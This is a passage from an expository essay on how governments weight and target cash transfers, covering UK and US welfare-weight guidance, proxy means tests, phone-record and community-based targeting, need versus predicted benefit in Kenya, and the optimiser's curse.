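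A government that follows the weights would have no protection against a series of reforms that returns it to where it started, even if, as defenders of the approach could reply, real governments make one reform at a time and rarely do this. The government also could not say which outcome it prefers on the first and last rows. Sher concludes that we can't generally capture wider ideas of fairness just by changing whose gains count more. An official who cares about equal pay for equal work may need a rule that ranks outcomes by how equal the pay is.

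Even consistent weights can be costly to apply when officials don't know what people want. If residents expect officials to act on their answers, they have a reason to exaggerate how much they would enjoy a new park. Well-designed payments between residents can make honesty worthwhile. Daske (2026) studied cases where people also differ in how much they care about one another, and officials can't observe this (*The Incentive Costs of Welfare Judgments*). Under most rules that weight people's benefits unequally, the payments don't balance, so the government has to add outside money or let some go to waste. Giving everyone's material benefits equal weight avoids this cost.

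### What the UK and US governments do

The February 2026 version of the UK government's Green Book tells officials to use the standard formula with an exponent of 1.3. They adjust incomes for household size and composition, then divide the national median by the affected group's median. They must show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones.

Using one median for a whole group can understate the weight on its poorest members. Suppose a group has equal numbers of people on £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the national median is £30,000. The group's median gives a weight of 1.7. If everyone gains the same amount, weighting each person's gain separately gives an average weight of 2.3.

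The government used 1.3 in some places and 1.0 in others. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) used 1.0 to calculate how much less an extra pound is worth to future people, who will probably be richer. The high estimate of the value of a WELLBY also uses 1.0, because it is based on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income.

In their independent review for HM Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026), Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both discounting and welfare weights. They considered anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. They chose a figure below Groom's own pooled estimate of 1.53 because some of the evidence behind that estimate concerns private decisions about risk and saving. They accept that inequality between people today and inequality between generations are different questions, but defend using one number for both as a simplification.

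The government then cut its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent (University of York, 2026). When HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October 2026, its notice mentioned only changes to discounting, so it is unclear whether the exponent for welfare weights also changed. Lowering the exponent from 1.3 to 1.25 would make little difference. For someone on a third of the median, the weight would fall from 4.2 to 3.9.

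The United States briefly allowed similar weights. Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies describe separately who gains and who loses, and decision makers judge how much this matters. In November 2023, OMB replaced it with a version that let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*). The suggested *η* was 1.4, which gives a person on a third of the reference income a weight of 4.7.

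The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. After an order from President Trump, the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, as Dudley describes. US agencies therefore no longer have official guidance that recommends a welfare weight.

Economists had disagreed about the change from the start. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, argued that an agency's main estimate should use ordinary market values and show effects on particular groups alongside it, so that decision makers can see efficiency and distribution separately. The think tank Equitable Growth replies, in *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, that unweighted analysis is biased against people on low incomes and that many agencies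 could correct for this. The British requirement to publish both totals addresses much of Blomquist's concern. It also lets readers see when a policy passes only because of the weights, as the £300 scheme does.

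## Predicting well-being for people who were never surveyed

Officials can apply a welfare weight to someone only if they know how well off that person is. In low- and middle-income countries, most workers have informal jobs, so no employer reports their pay to the government. Officials could ask people what they earn, but many who are not poor might report a low income to qualify for payments. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Social Protection in the Developing World*, show that in a simple model this underreporting would not matter if everyone were equally reluctant to lie, because officials could work out how much people had understated their income and correct for it. In practice, a programme based on reported income would reward people who lie more readily than others.

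Surveying everybody's consumption would cost too much. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detailed survey in southern Bangladesh cost about $10 per household. At that price, surveying all 41 million households in the country would cost about $410 million, more than the typical budget of $10 million to $300 million for a government cash programme there. Many governments therefore survey a small sample and use the results to predict consumption for everyone else.

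### How a proxy means test works

The usual tool is a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from traits that are easy to observe. Officials

1. survey a sample of households in detail and calculate what each one consumes;
2. use regression to estimate how the logarithm of consumption varies with traits an interviewer can check, such as the roof, the number of rooms or a motorbike;
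3. send interviewers to every household to record only those traits;
4. put the traits into the formula to get a predicted consumption for each household;
5. pay the households below a cut-off, or a fixed number of those with the lowest predictions.

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes an Indonesian programme in which the government recorded 49 traits and estimated a separate formula for each district. In Bangladesh, a short interview of this kind took about 15 minutes and cost $1.25 per household, compared with a median of $4 in other studies.

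Suppose our welfare office had never surveyed households A, B and C and used this invented formula:

ln(*monthly consumption per person*) = 6.5 + 0.2 (owns home) + 0.25 (refrigerator) + 0.3 (car) − 0.1 (each member after the first)

| Household | Traits | Predicted consumption per person | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Owns home, refrigerator, one member | 1,043 | 900 |
| B | Refrigerator, car, four members | 854 | 500 |
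| C | Refrigerator, two members | 773 | 750 |

B consumes the least per person, but the office would give its one transfer to C because C has no car and doesn't own its home. Perhaps B bought its car before one of the parents lost a job. Proxy means tests are fairly good at showing what a household can usually afford, but they miss recent misfortunes. Alatas and colleagues give the example of a family that falls into poverty when someone becomes too ill to work, but still has a large house. The daughter's care for her father doesn't affect C's score either.

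### Why predictions bunch towards the average

Two families with the same traits get the same prediction, even if one consumes twice as much as the other. The prediction is roughly the average for families like them, so predictions vary less than consumption does.

Suppose the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed and the formula explains a fraction *R*² of its variance. Then, for households at a given level of consumption,

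*average predicted log = mean log + R² × (actual log − mean log)*

Predictions are typically too high for very poor households and too low for rich ones. If *R*² is 0.5 and median consumption is 1,000, the typical prediction is 500 for households that consume 250 and 2,000 for households that consume 4,000.

The regression is working correctly, since households with a prediction of 500 typically consume 500. But a family that consumes 250 is usually worse off than its traits suggest, so its prediction is usually too high.

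Bunching causes the most trouble when a programme compares predictions with a fixed poverty line. If a fifth of people are below the line and *R*² is 0.5, only about 12 percent have predictions below it, and the programme reaches about 39 percent of the poor. The programme can do better by paying the fifth of people with the lowest predictions. It then reaches about 57 percent of the fifth who are actually poorest, compared with 20 percent for a lottery. The other 43 percent lose their places to people who are better off. Even if the formula explained three-quarters of the variance, the programme would reach only about 71 percent.

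Under the same assumptions, the very poorest are the most likely to be selected. Someone at the first percentile of consumption has an 87 percent chance, compared with 38 percent for someone at the nineteenth.

The Indonesian test did worse than this calculation suggests. Its formulas explained 48 percent of the variance on average, and about 30 percent of households received a payment. With normally distributed data, it should have reached about 60 percent of the poor, but it reached only 48 percent. It missed 48 percent of the very poor, nearly as large a share as the 55 percent it missed among those just below the poverty line. One likely reason is that officials estimated the formulas from 2007 surveys and used them at the end of 2008. Another is that they fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood in advance. The consumption survey that the researchers used to check the results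 also had errors, which makes any method look less accurate than it is.

### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

Phone companies already hold records of how people use their phones, so a government can use these records to predict consumption without visiting anyone. Togo did this during the Covid-19 pandemic for Novissi, an emergency cash programme. Satellite images helped to identify the poorer cantons (small local districts), and a machine-learning model used phone records to predict how well off subscribers were.

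In *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, Pritadrajati (2026) reports that this approach reached 47 percent of the poor in the rural part of the programme, compared with 33 percent for choosing people by where they lived. Choosing by location worked poorly there because it couldn't separate richer from poorer households within communities that were already poor.

Location is much more useful across the whole country. Aiken and colleagues used a national survey to simulate a programme for the poorest 29 percent. Targeting by phone records identified 50 percent of this group, compared with 48 percent for targeting the poorest cantons and 63 percent for a proxy means test. The comparison favours phone records because it excludes households without a phone number that could be matched to the data.

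The Bangladesh study tested phone records directly against older methods. In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly, working with the government, gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in part of Cox's Bazar, a southern district, with the aim of reaching the poorest 21 percent. Aiken and colleagues surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households in the area and compared three main ways of finding the poorest:

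- The phone model used 1,578 statistics about each phone, such as how often its owner called, topped up credit and moved between cell towers.
- The proxy means test used 45 household traits.
- In each of 180 neighbourhoods, a meeting of 12 to 25 residents ranked the households.

They trained the two statistical models on three-quarters of the households, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The table also includes some simpler methods. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking matched the ranking by consumption, where 1 is a perfect match.

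| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 21% | 0.00 |
| Location | 24% | 0.09 |
| Community meeting | 26% | 0.15 |
| Phone records | 32% | 0.23 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% | 0.51 |
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.65 |

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With the same 45 traits, ordinary regression found 51 percent of the poorest households, almost exactly as many as the best machine-learning model. Adding phone records to the traits generally didn't help. The phone predictions also fell in a narrow range, from roughly $4 to $9 per person a day, while surveyed consumption went up to about $40.

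Phone records perform worse than a proxy means test but cost less. Aiken and colleagues calculated that, with a budget of about $5 million, each recipient in Bangladesh would get $236 if the programme used phone records and $229 if it used a proxy means test. They then added up the gains in utility, with an inequality parameter of 3. The proxy means test achieved 58.5 percent of the gain from perfect targeting, phone records 45.1 percent and a lottery 32.6 percent. In Togo, where interviews cost more and the phone model was more accurate, phone records did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1 percent against 65.7.

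Phone records are therefore most useful when a programme has little money to screen each household. If interviews cost $4 each, phone records are the better choice in Bangladesh for budgets up to about $15 per household screened.

The result also depends on the inequality parameter, whose value of 3 is far above the 1.3 in the UK's Green Book. A high value puts great weight on reaching the poorest people, so it favours accurate methods. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated programme. When it measured success with a utility function of this kind instead of the number of poor households found, the conclusion reversed, and spending much of the initial budget on collecting data became worthwhile. An office therefore has to make an ethical choice about inequality before it can decide how much accuracy to pay for.

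### People without phones

A model that predicts well-being from phone data can't rank people who have no phone. In Togo, 15 percent of people live in households without one. If poor people lacked phones at the same rate as everyone else, even a perfect model could identify only 85 percent of them, and fewer if they lacked phones more often.

In Bangladesh, only 4 percent of surveyed households had no phone, and they were not poorer on average. They consumed $6.49 per person a day, compared with $6.15 for households with phones. How serious the problem is may therefore vary by country, and officials can measure it only with a survey that includes people without phones.

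Aiken and colleagues assumed that any household the model could not rank would be last in line. This rule is simple to use in a simulation, but in a real programme it would exclude some very poor people, however good the model was. The programme could instead send interviewers only to the households the model could not rank.

Pritadrajati points out that the problem isn't limited to phone data. A salaried worker has records of wages, taxes and insurance payments, while someone who sells food from home or works on a farm at harvest time may have almost none. A model can become more accurate on average and still miss the same people.

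### Models that age

Most developing countries update the data behind their proxy means tests only every few years. In the meantime, children are born, people lose jobs and roofs fall in. If Household B sold its car, it would keep its high score until an interviewer came back and recorded the sale.

Both the formula and the data it uses go out of date. Suppose that only well-off people own smartphones one year, but five years later cheap ones are everywhere. An office still using the old formula would turn away poor families because they had bought a smartphone. Phone records can supply fresh data every month, but officials still need a new consumption survey to learn how those data now relate to consumption. Aiken and colleagues collected their consumption data at a single point in time, so they couldn't test which method stays accurate longest.

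Consumption changes over time. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that a family can move in and out of poverty within a year, and that survey estimates depend on how researchers design the survey. A model that predicts last year's survey well can therefore be poor at identifying who is hungry this month.

### Errors that differ between groups

A formula can be right on average for every group and still treat equally poor people differently. Suppose it uses only whether a household lives in a town, and average consumption is 1,200 in towns and 600 in the countryside. The formula then predicts 1,200 for an urban family and 600 for a rural family, even if both consume only 400. If help goes to households with predictions below 700, only the rural family gets it. Adding more traits makes such gaps smaller, but the formula will still tend to predict higher consumption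 for poor members of better-off groups than for equally poor members of worse-off groups.

The Bangladesh data show a gap of this kind between large and small households. Among households with the same consumption per person, the proxy means test was about 16 percentage points more likely to select a household that was one standard deviation larger. The phone model and the community meetings did not clearly favour large households. The proxy means test was also less likely to select households with an older head. It could therefore exclude a retired woman who lives alone, like the one in household A, even if she is very poor.

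Phone records and community meetings were both slightly less accurate for households in ethnic and religious minorities. The proxy means test was the most accurate of the three methods in every group the researchers examined. An office that reported only its overall accuracy would miss these differences.

The two kinds of mistake may also have different consequences. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* cites Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah's study of an Indonesian cash programme, which found that fewer people took part in community groups and crime was higher in places where more money went to ineligible households. Leaving out eligible households had no significant association with either. These are only correlations, and a family that is left out and goes without food may suffer badly without affecting the crime rate.

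### When a village disagrees with the survey

In all these accuracy figures, a choice counts as a mistake if it conflicts with a consumption survey. Indonesians have often disagreed with the official lists. The World Bank estimated that the country's main cash programme missed 47 percent of the poor in 2005–2006. More than 2,000 village officials later refused to take part because of protests about who was on the list.

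Alatas and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the government in 640 villages, using one neighbourhood of about 54 households in each. Some households in each neighbourhood would receive a single payment of about $3, roughly a day's wage. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods of choosing the recipients. In one group, the government used the proxy means test. In another, residents held a meeting where a facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the best off. The facilitator held up a card for each household, asked who was better off, and pinned the card where the meeting decided. In the remaining neighbourhoods, a meeting drew up a shortlist and the government used the proxy means test to choose from it.

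The proxy means test was slightly better when judged by consumption, misclassifying 30 percent of households compared with 33 percent for the meetings. The difference came mostly from households near the poverty line, and the researchers estimated that in a programme of normal size it would not significantly affect the poverty rate. The results are very different when we judge the rankings by other standards.

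| Rank correlation with | Proxy means test | Community meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| People's ratings of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Local leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money after a meeting than after a proxy means test, which is the opposite of what we would expect if powerful residents had steered the money to their friends. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main explanation either, because neighbours' rankings contained information about consumption that the formula lacked.

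The villagers apparently had a different idea of need. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked those headed by widows about ten percentile points poorer than others. They ranked people with well-connected relatives as better off, perhaps because such people can get help in a bad year. They also ranked larger households as better off, which is consistent with an equivalence scale that allows for sharing. The official measure divided a household's consumption by the number of people in it, so some of the villagers' rankings that were counted as errors may reflect a more sensible scale than the government's.

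The meetings also led to about 60 percent fewer complaints than the proxy means test, but people may simply prefer a list drawn up locally, whether or not the villagers chose better. Satisfaction was about the same when only a few local leaders attended as when everyone was invited, and it didn't depend on how closely the list matched the proxy means test. However, people also wanted to add and remove fewer names after the meetings, which suggests that they agreed more with the choices themselves. The shortlist method did worse than the proxy means test on consumption and was much less popular than the meetings.

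In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues (2025) found that a national roll-out of community targeting in Indonesia performed much as the earlier experiment had. Villages again gave extra weight to widowhood and recent illness, and were slightly worse at identifying households with low consumption than a fully up-to-date proxy means test would have been. Real proxy means tests are often out of date, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

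The method did much worse in Bangladesh, where the meetings identified only 26 percent of the poorest households. When the researchers asked households privately to rate their neighbours and themselves, the combined ratings identified 31 percent, so the public meetings may have missed some of what people knew. A different idea of need doesn't explain the poor result well, because the meetings' rankings were only slightly closer to people's views of their own wealth than to their consumption.

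In Central Java, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, found little evidence that neighbours notice sudden misfortunes that a formula misses, which supporters of community meetings often argue. However, IFPRI's *Who gets what?* (2026) reports an experiment in 180 Ethiopian communities in which local leaders with more freedom to choose recipients reached poorer and conflict-affected households that fixed rules were more likely to miss. Local knowledge may be more useful for identifying households hit by a visible disaster than those that had a bad month at work.

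### Choosing what to predict

Suppose a village ranks a widow as its neediest person and a consumption survey puts her in the middle. Better data can't settle which is right, because the two rankings may measure different things. *Target What?* (Hanna, Breza and colleagues, 2026) is about what programmes should aim at.

The main argument for using consumption is that it applies the same standard everywhere. Villagers at a meeting can say who is poorest in their neighbourhood, but not whether that person is poorer than someone 500 kilometres away, and a minister dividing a budget between regions needs a common measure. The main argument for relying on villagers' judgement is that consumption per head leaves out things that clearly affect how well off people are, such as disability, security and having someone to turn to. A government could use consumption to decide how much money each village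 gets and let the villagers choose the recipients, which is close to what the Indonesian experiment did.

Officials can easily lose sight of this choice once a computer produces the ranking. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on SISFOH, Peru's system for deciding who is eligible for social support. They argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and who it thinks deserves help. An official who sees only a score may start to think "poor" means "has a low score". Even a perfect measure of need would not show who would gain most from a payment.

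### Asking a language model

An office that cared most about life satisfaction could try to predict that instead. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this, using data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They compared four models' estimates with the people's own answers.

The models captured broad patterns, such as how life satisfaction relates to income and health. They were less accurate in countries that their training data covered poorly. In another experiment, the researchers found signs that the models were relying on similarities in wording rather than an understanding of what affects well-being. Giving the models research findings from the poorly covered countries improved their estimates considerably but did not eliminate the gap in accuracy.

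Developers have released much stronger models since then, and these may reason better about unfamiliar places. But the errors were largest for countries with few surveys, where an office would have most use for the method.

A language model given only a few facts about each person has the same limit as a proxy means test. Two daughters with the same age, income and hours of care would get the same estimate, even if one had close friends nearby and the other had nobody to talk to.

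## Choosing recipients by need or by predicted benefit

The poorest applicant isn't always the one who would gain most from a payment. A grant might let one family start a business that doubles its income, but barely change the life of someone too ill to work. An office that wants its budget to do as much good as possible therefore has to predict both how much each applicant would consume without the payment and how much the payment would add.

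### Need and benefit in one formula

Let *Y* be a person's consumption without aid, Δ the gain from aid, and *W* a function that turns consumption into well-being. Suppose the office can pay a fixed number of people. The total is highest when it ranks applicants by

*W*(*Y* + Δ) − *W*(*Y*)

and pays those at the top of the list.

Suppose one applicant consumes 50 and would gain 20, while another consumes 80 and would gain 40. *W* is the logarithm of consumption when the inequality parameter *η* is 1, and −1 divided by consumption when *η* is 2.

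| Applicant | Without aid | With aid | Rise in *W*, *η* = 1 | Rise in *W*, *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 50 | 70 | 0.336 | 0.0057 |
| Richer | 80 | 120 | 0.405 | 0.0042 |

The office should pay the richer applicant if *η* is 1 and the poorer one if it is 2. The choice switches at about 1.37. An official using the UK government's 1.3 would pay the richer applicant, while one using Groom and Maddison's estimate of 1.53 would pay the poorer.

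If both applicants gained the same amount, the poorer one would rank higher for any *η* above zero. Ranking people by need alone therefore works well when gains hardly vary between them. It is hard to find out whether gains vary, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without a payment.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with data from a GiveDirectly programme in rural western Kenya. The charity, which Niehaus co-founded, paid about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages, about three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year. Households with thatched roofs in the other villages received nothing and served as the comparison group.

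They had data on 4,749 of these households and used 16 traits like those in a proxy means test, such as household size and whether the family owned livestock. To predict each household's consumption and gain, they

1. grew decision trees, which sort households into small groups by asking a series of questions about their traits;
2. predicted consumption without aid from the average in each group, and averaged the predictions of many trees, which together make up a random forest;
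3. grew a second forest, called a causal forest, whose questions separate households that gain a lot from those that gain little, and estimated the gain in each group by comparing paid and unpaid households;
4. trained both forests on four-fifths of the households, made predictions for the remaining fifth, and repeated the whole process with 150 random splits.

Only 26 percent of the households in the poorer half, ranked by predicted consumption per person, were also in the half with the largest predicted gains. If need and benefit had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 50 percent.

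The table compares the two halves in dollars a year, adjusted for local prices. The consumption figures come from the December 2022 version of the paper by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues.

| | Poorest half | Most affected half |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without aid | $503 | $911 |
| Gain in the household's consumption | $247 | $405 |
| Average household size | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Widows | 36% | 12% |

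Consumption was 45 percent lower in the poorest half, but the gain was 64 percent larger in the most affected half. The size of the gap in gains is very uncertain, since the researchers' preferred margin of error runs from −$31 to $268 and so includes zero. They could still reject the hypothesis that the transfer raised every household's consumption by the same amount, but not the same hypothesis for assets or income.

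Household size was by far the best predictor of both need and benefit. Every household received the same payment, regardless of size. Dividing the average gains by the average household sizes gives about $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the most affected half. The most affected households gained more in total only because they had twice as many members. So in Kenya, choosing between need and benefit largely means choosing between small households and large ones, and the choice might look different in a programme that paid per person.

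The conflict also depends on what the office measures. On an index of how often people skipped meals or went to bed hungry, the poorest half gained about as much as the most affected half. Haushofer and his co-authors think this index behaves like a per-person measure. They prefer the household's total food consumption, which rose by $73 in the poorest half and $131 in the most affected half.

### Whom a planner would choose

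The researchers then asked which half of the households a planner with both predictions would pay. In their main analysis, an extra dollar to someone who consumes *y* counts *e*^(−*αy*), so a higher *α* favours the poor more. The second column below, which is not in the paper, shows how much more a dollar counts for someone at the poorest half's average of $503 than for someone at the most affected half's average of $911.

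| *α* | Relative value of a dollar to the poorer person | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the most affected half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing people by need alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The table supports this, since even a planner who values the poorer person's dollar 21 times as much as the richer person's would leave out 9 percent of the poorest half.

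But the table doesn't show that a government with ordinary values should mostly ignore need. Under the standard formula, the relative value of the poorer person's dollar is 2.2 at *η* = 1.3 and 3.3 at *η* = 2. Both values fall between the third and fourth rows, where the share of the poorest half chosen rises from 54 to 91 percent. When the researchers applied the standard formula directly, the share was 53 percent at *η* = 2. However, to avoid negative numbers, they first shifted everyone's consumption by the same amount, which changes how strongly the formula favours the poor.

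A planner who uses both predictions may not have to give up much of either goal. In one version of the analysis, the group chosen at a moderate *α* would have consumed $554 per person without aid, compared with $505 in the poorest half. Its households gained $429, slightly more than the $405 in the most affected half. The extra $24 is presumably due to chance, because the forest had predicted a smaller gain for this group than for the most affected half. Even so, the planner found many households that were both poor and likely to gain.

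These calculations leave out gains to neighbours. An earlier study of the programme estimated that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. If households that gain more also spend more in local shops, this is a reason to put more weight on benefit. The researchers found no reliable differences in how much households gained from their neighbours' transfers, but they could not tell from their data which recipients helped their neighbours most.

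### What a large gain means

One household may gain more than another because it has better opportunities or because it wants different things. Suppose two sisters with the same skills each receive $1,000. One buys a sewing machine, and her consumption rises by $300 a year. The other works fewer hours and consumes the same as before. An office that maximises consumption would pay only the sister who sews, although both had the same opportunity and each did what she preferred.

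If the office believes gains differ because of opportunities, it can claim to serve people's own goals. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that households might agree to such a rule if they didn't yet know which opportunities they would have. But if gains differ because of preferences, the office is imposing its own view that consumption is better than rest, or saving better than spending now.

The Kenyan evidence suggests that some households gained more because they had better business opportunities. Households with larger early gains in assets also tended to have larger early gains in consumption. If the main difference had been that some families saved and others spent, those with large early gains in assets would be expected to have small early gains in consumption. The most affected households also did not increase their working hours more than the poorest did. But household size affects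 all these outcomes, so it could produce much of the pattern without any difference in business opportunities.

Even if opportunities explain the gains, choosing people by benefit can reward those who already have an advantage. A widow with no other adult in the house may gain little because nobody can mind a stall while she farms, and a member of a minority may gain little because shopkeepers won't buy from them. An office that passes over such people because of their low predicted gains adds to the disadvantage that made the gains low. Sen's example of a disabled person who gets less utility from the same income raises the same problem.

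Haushofer and his co-authors accept this objection. They suggest that people who gain little from one payment may need larger or longer support, or a different kind of help. An office could then give cash to the households that would gain most and work on removing the barriers that hold back the others. This is a good answer only if the other help exists. If the government offers only cash, a widow whom the formula excludes gets nothing.

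Another answer is to give some groups extra weight. In the Indonesian experiment, villagers ranked widows as needier than other people with the same consumption. The Kenyan researchers calculated that these rankings imply a weight 47 to 60 percent higher for widows. Applying such weights in Kenya, with *α* at 0.001, raised the share of the poorest half chosen from 54 to 59 percent. This seems a small change for such a large weight, and it still leaves out many of the poorest households.

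The objection is weaker where poor people gain as much as others. Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer studied a cash programme in Niger in 2021 and found no evidence of a conflict between need and benefit. In Sudan, however, transfers seemed to help poorer households less, according to *Can digital cash transfers serve those in active conflict?* (Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2025). They also seemed to help larger households less, the opposite of the main Kenyan result. The Sudanese study measured hunger and mental health, so the two findings may not conflict. But an office in Sudan that used the Kenyan formula could easily choose the wrong recipients.

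### The optimiser's curse

Even if everyone agreed on the ethics, choosing households by predicted gain would have another problem: the predictions for those chosen would tend to be too high. Suppose 1,000 households would all gain exactly 30 from a payment, and the office's estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the office pays the ten households with the highest estimates, their average predicted gain will be about 57, but they will gain only 30.

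This is the optimiser's curse, in which options picked for their high estimates tend to turn out worse than estimated. None of the estimates was biased before the office chose. But a household is more likely to reach the top of the list if the error in its estimate is large and positive, so the office tends to choose households whose gains it has overestimated. A longer list makes this worse. With 100,000 households, the top ten would appear to gain almost 70.

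One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average:

*corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)*

where *k* is the variance of the true gains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the example, the true gains don't vary, so *k* is 0 and every corrected estimate is 30. Suppose instead that the true gains are normally distributed around 30 with a standard deviation of 5. Then *k* is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. The ten highest estimates average about 60 and shrink to about 36, which is what those households would really gain on average. Choosing them is better than a lottery, but only by 6.

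Shrinkage corrects the office's expectations without changing the ranking if all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can also change the ranking if some are noisier than others. Suppose one household has an estimated gain of 60 with a typical error of 20, and another has an estimate of 45 with a typical error of 5. With the same spread of true gains, the estimates shrink to about 32 and 37.5, so the second household should come first. An office that doesn't shrink its estimates will tend to favour people whose estimates are the noisiest.

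### Overconfident regressions in Kenya

An office can check for the curse with a held-out test, using some of its data to decide whom to choose and separate data to measure the gain among similar people. This test can't measure a single household's gain, but if payments were assigned at random, the office can compare the paid and unpaid members of the chosen group.

The Kenyan researchers ran this test on their forests and on two kinds of regression: ordinary regression, which many governments use for proxy means tests, and the lasso, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Both regressions included combinations of traits as well as the traits themselves. The table shows the gain in consumption in the half of households that each method identified as most affected. The average gain among all households was $310.

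| Method | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | $326 | $405 |
| Lasso | $494 | $314 |
| Ordinary regression | $821 | $351 |

The ordinary regression predicted more than twice the gain that the households it chose actually had, and those households gained little more than households picked by lottery would have. The forest's predictions were too low, but the group it chose had the largest measured gain, although its lead over the regression's group could be partly chance.

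The lasso's shrinkage didn't prevent the problem, probably because neither regression predicts gains directly. The researchers had to predict consumption with aid and without it, then subtract the second from the first, so the estimated gain included errors from both predictions. A causal forest estimates differences in the gain itself.

Subtracting also hid much of the conflict between need and benefit. Ordinary regression put 59 percent of the poorest half in the most affected half, compared with the forest's 26 percent. If the widows in the survey who received no aid happened to have a bad month, the regression would predict too little consumption for widows without aid. It subtracts that figure to get the gain, so it would also overestimate how much widows gain. Such errors could lead an official to conclude that helping the poorest and helping those who gain most are nearly the same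 thing.

The held-out test in Kenya used households from the same area and period as the training data, so it doesn't measure how the rule would perform elsewhere or ten years later. An office can also bring the curse back by testing fifty rules on the same held-out data and keeping the one with the best result.

### Transfers designed to minimise poverty

An office can avoid predicting gains by assuming that a dollar raises everyone's living standard by a dollar. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption, so it needs only ordinary consumption surveys, not an experiment. The Kenyan study held the payment fixed and examined who should get it, but this method also decides how much to pay each household.

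Sahoo and her co-authors minimise the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall below the poverty line, rather than the number of poor people, to avoid neglecting the poorest. Suppose the line is 100, one person consumes 40, another consumes 90, and the office has 10 to spend. It can reduce the number of poor people only by paying the person on 90.

A dollar closes the poverty gap by the same amount whichever poor person receives it, but does nothing for the gap if the recipient is already above the poverty line. Officials can't see people's consumption, only traits such as the roof, so the next dollar should go to the kind of household most likely to still be poor after the payments it has already received.

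Suppose half the households in a district have thatched roofs, with consumption spread evenly between 40 and 140. The other half have metal roofs, with consumption spread evenly between 80 and 180. With a poverty line of 100, 60 percent of the thatched households and 20 percent of the metal-roofed households are poor. The office should pay only the thatched households until each has received 40. Both groups then have a poverty rate of 20 percent, so the office should pay them equally from that point.

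To bring poverty down to 1 percent, the office would have to pay 59 to each thatched household and 19 to each metal-roofed one. That averages 39, far less than giving 100 to everyone, but almost four times the original gap of 10 per household. The office spends more than the gap because it can't tell who is poor within each group, so it pays many people who aren't poor and pays others more than they need.

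Sahoo and her co-authors applied their method to surveys from 19 countries where 43 percent of the world's extremely poor people live. They estimated the annual cost of cutting the poverty rate in these countries from 13 to 1 percent, using a poverty line of $2.15 a day.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Payments that vary with a household's traits | $149 billion |
| One fixed payment for every chosen household | $201 billion |
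| Cost of the varying payments relative to the reduction in the poverty gap | 5.4 times |
| Cost of the varying payments relative to paying everyone the full poverty line | 21% |

Extending the results to the rest of the world, they estimate that cutting global poverty to 1 percent would cost about $335 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of global GDP. This covers the payments but not the expense of delivery, and many of the surveys date from before the pandemic. With the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3.00 a day, the cost for the 19 countries would be about 1.5 times as high.

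In the formula at the start of this section, Sahoo and colleagues set Δ equal to the payment. Their *W* rises by one for each dollar up to the poverty line and is flat above it. A widow therefore can't lose her place on the list because she has fewer opportunities than her neighbours, and nobody can reach the top because an error inflated their predicted gain. But the office also ignores real differences in what people can do with the money.

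The assumption that living standards rise by exactly the amount of the payment may understate or overstate the gain. Sahoo and her co-authors argue that a family that saves part of its payment must think saving leaves it at least as well off as spending everything would. They also cite reviews in which transfers tended to increase people's work and earnings. But payments on this scale could raise prices or the exchange rate, and the estimate excludes these effects.

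The method also treats measured consumption as a person's true living standard. A family that forgets to report some of its meals looks poorer than it is, which could make the estimated cost too high. Unequal sharing within families could make the estimate too low. In the Bangladeshi survey that recorded what each person consumed, children were far more likely than men to be poor. A payment that raised a family's average consumption just above the poverty line would count as ending its poverty, even if the children still consumed too little.

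## How behaviour and preferences change once a system uses the measure

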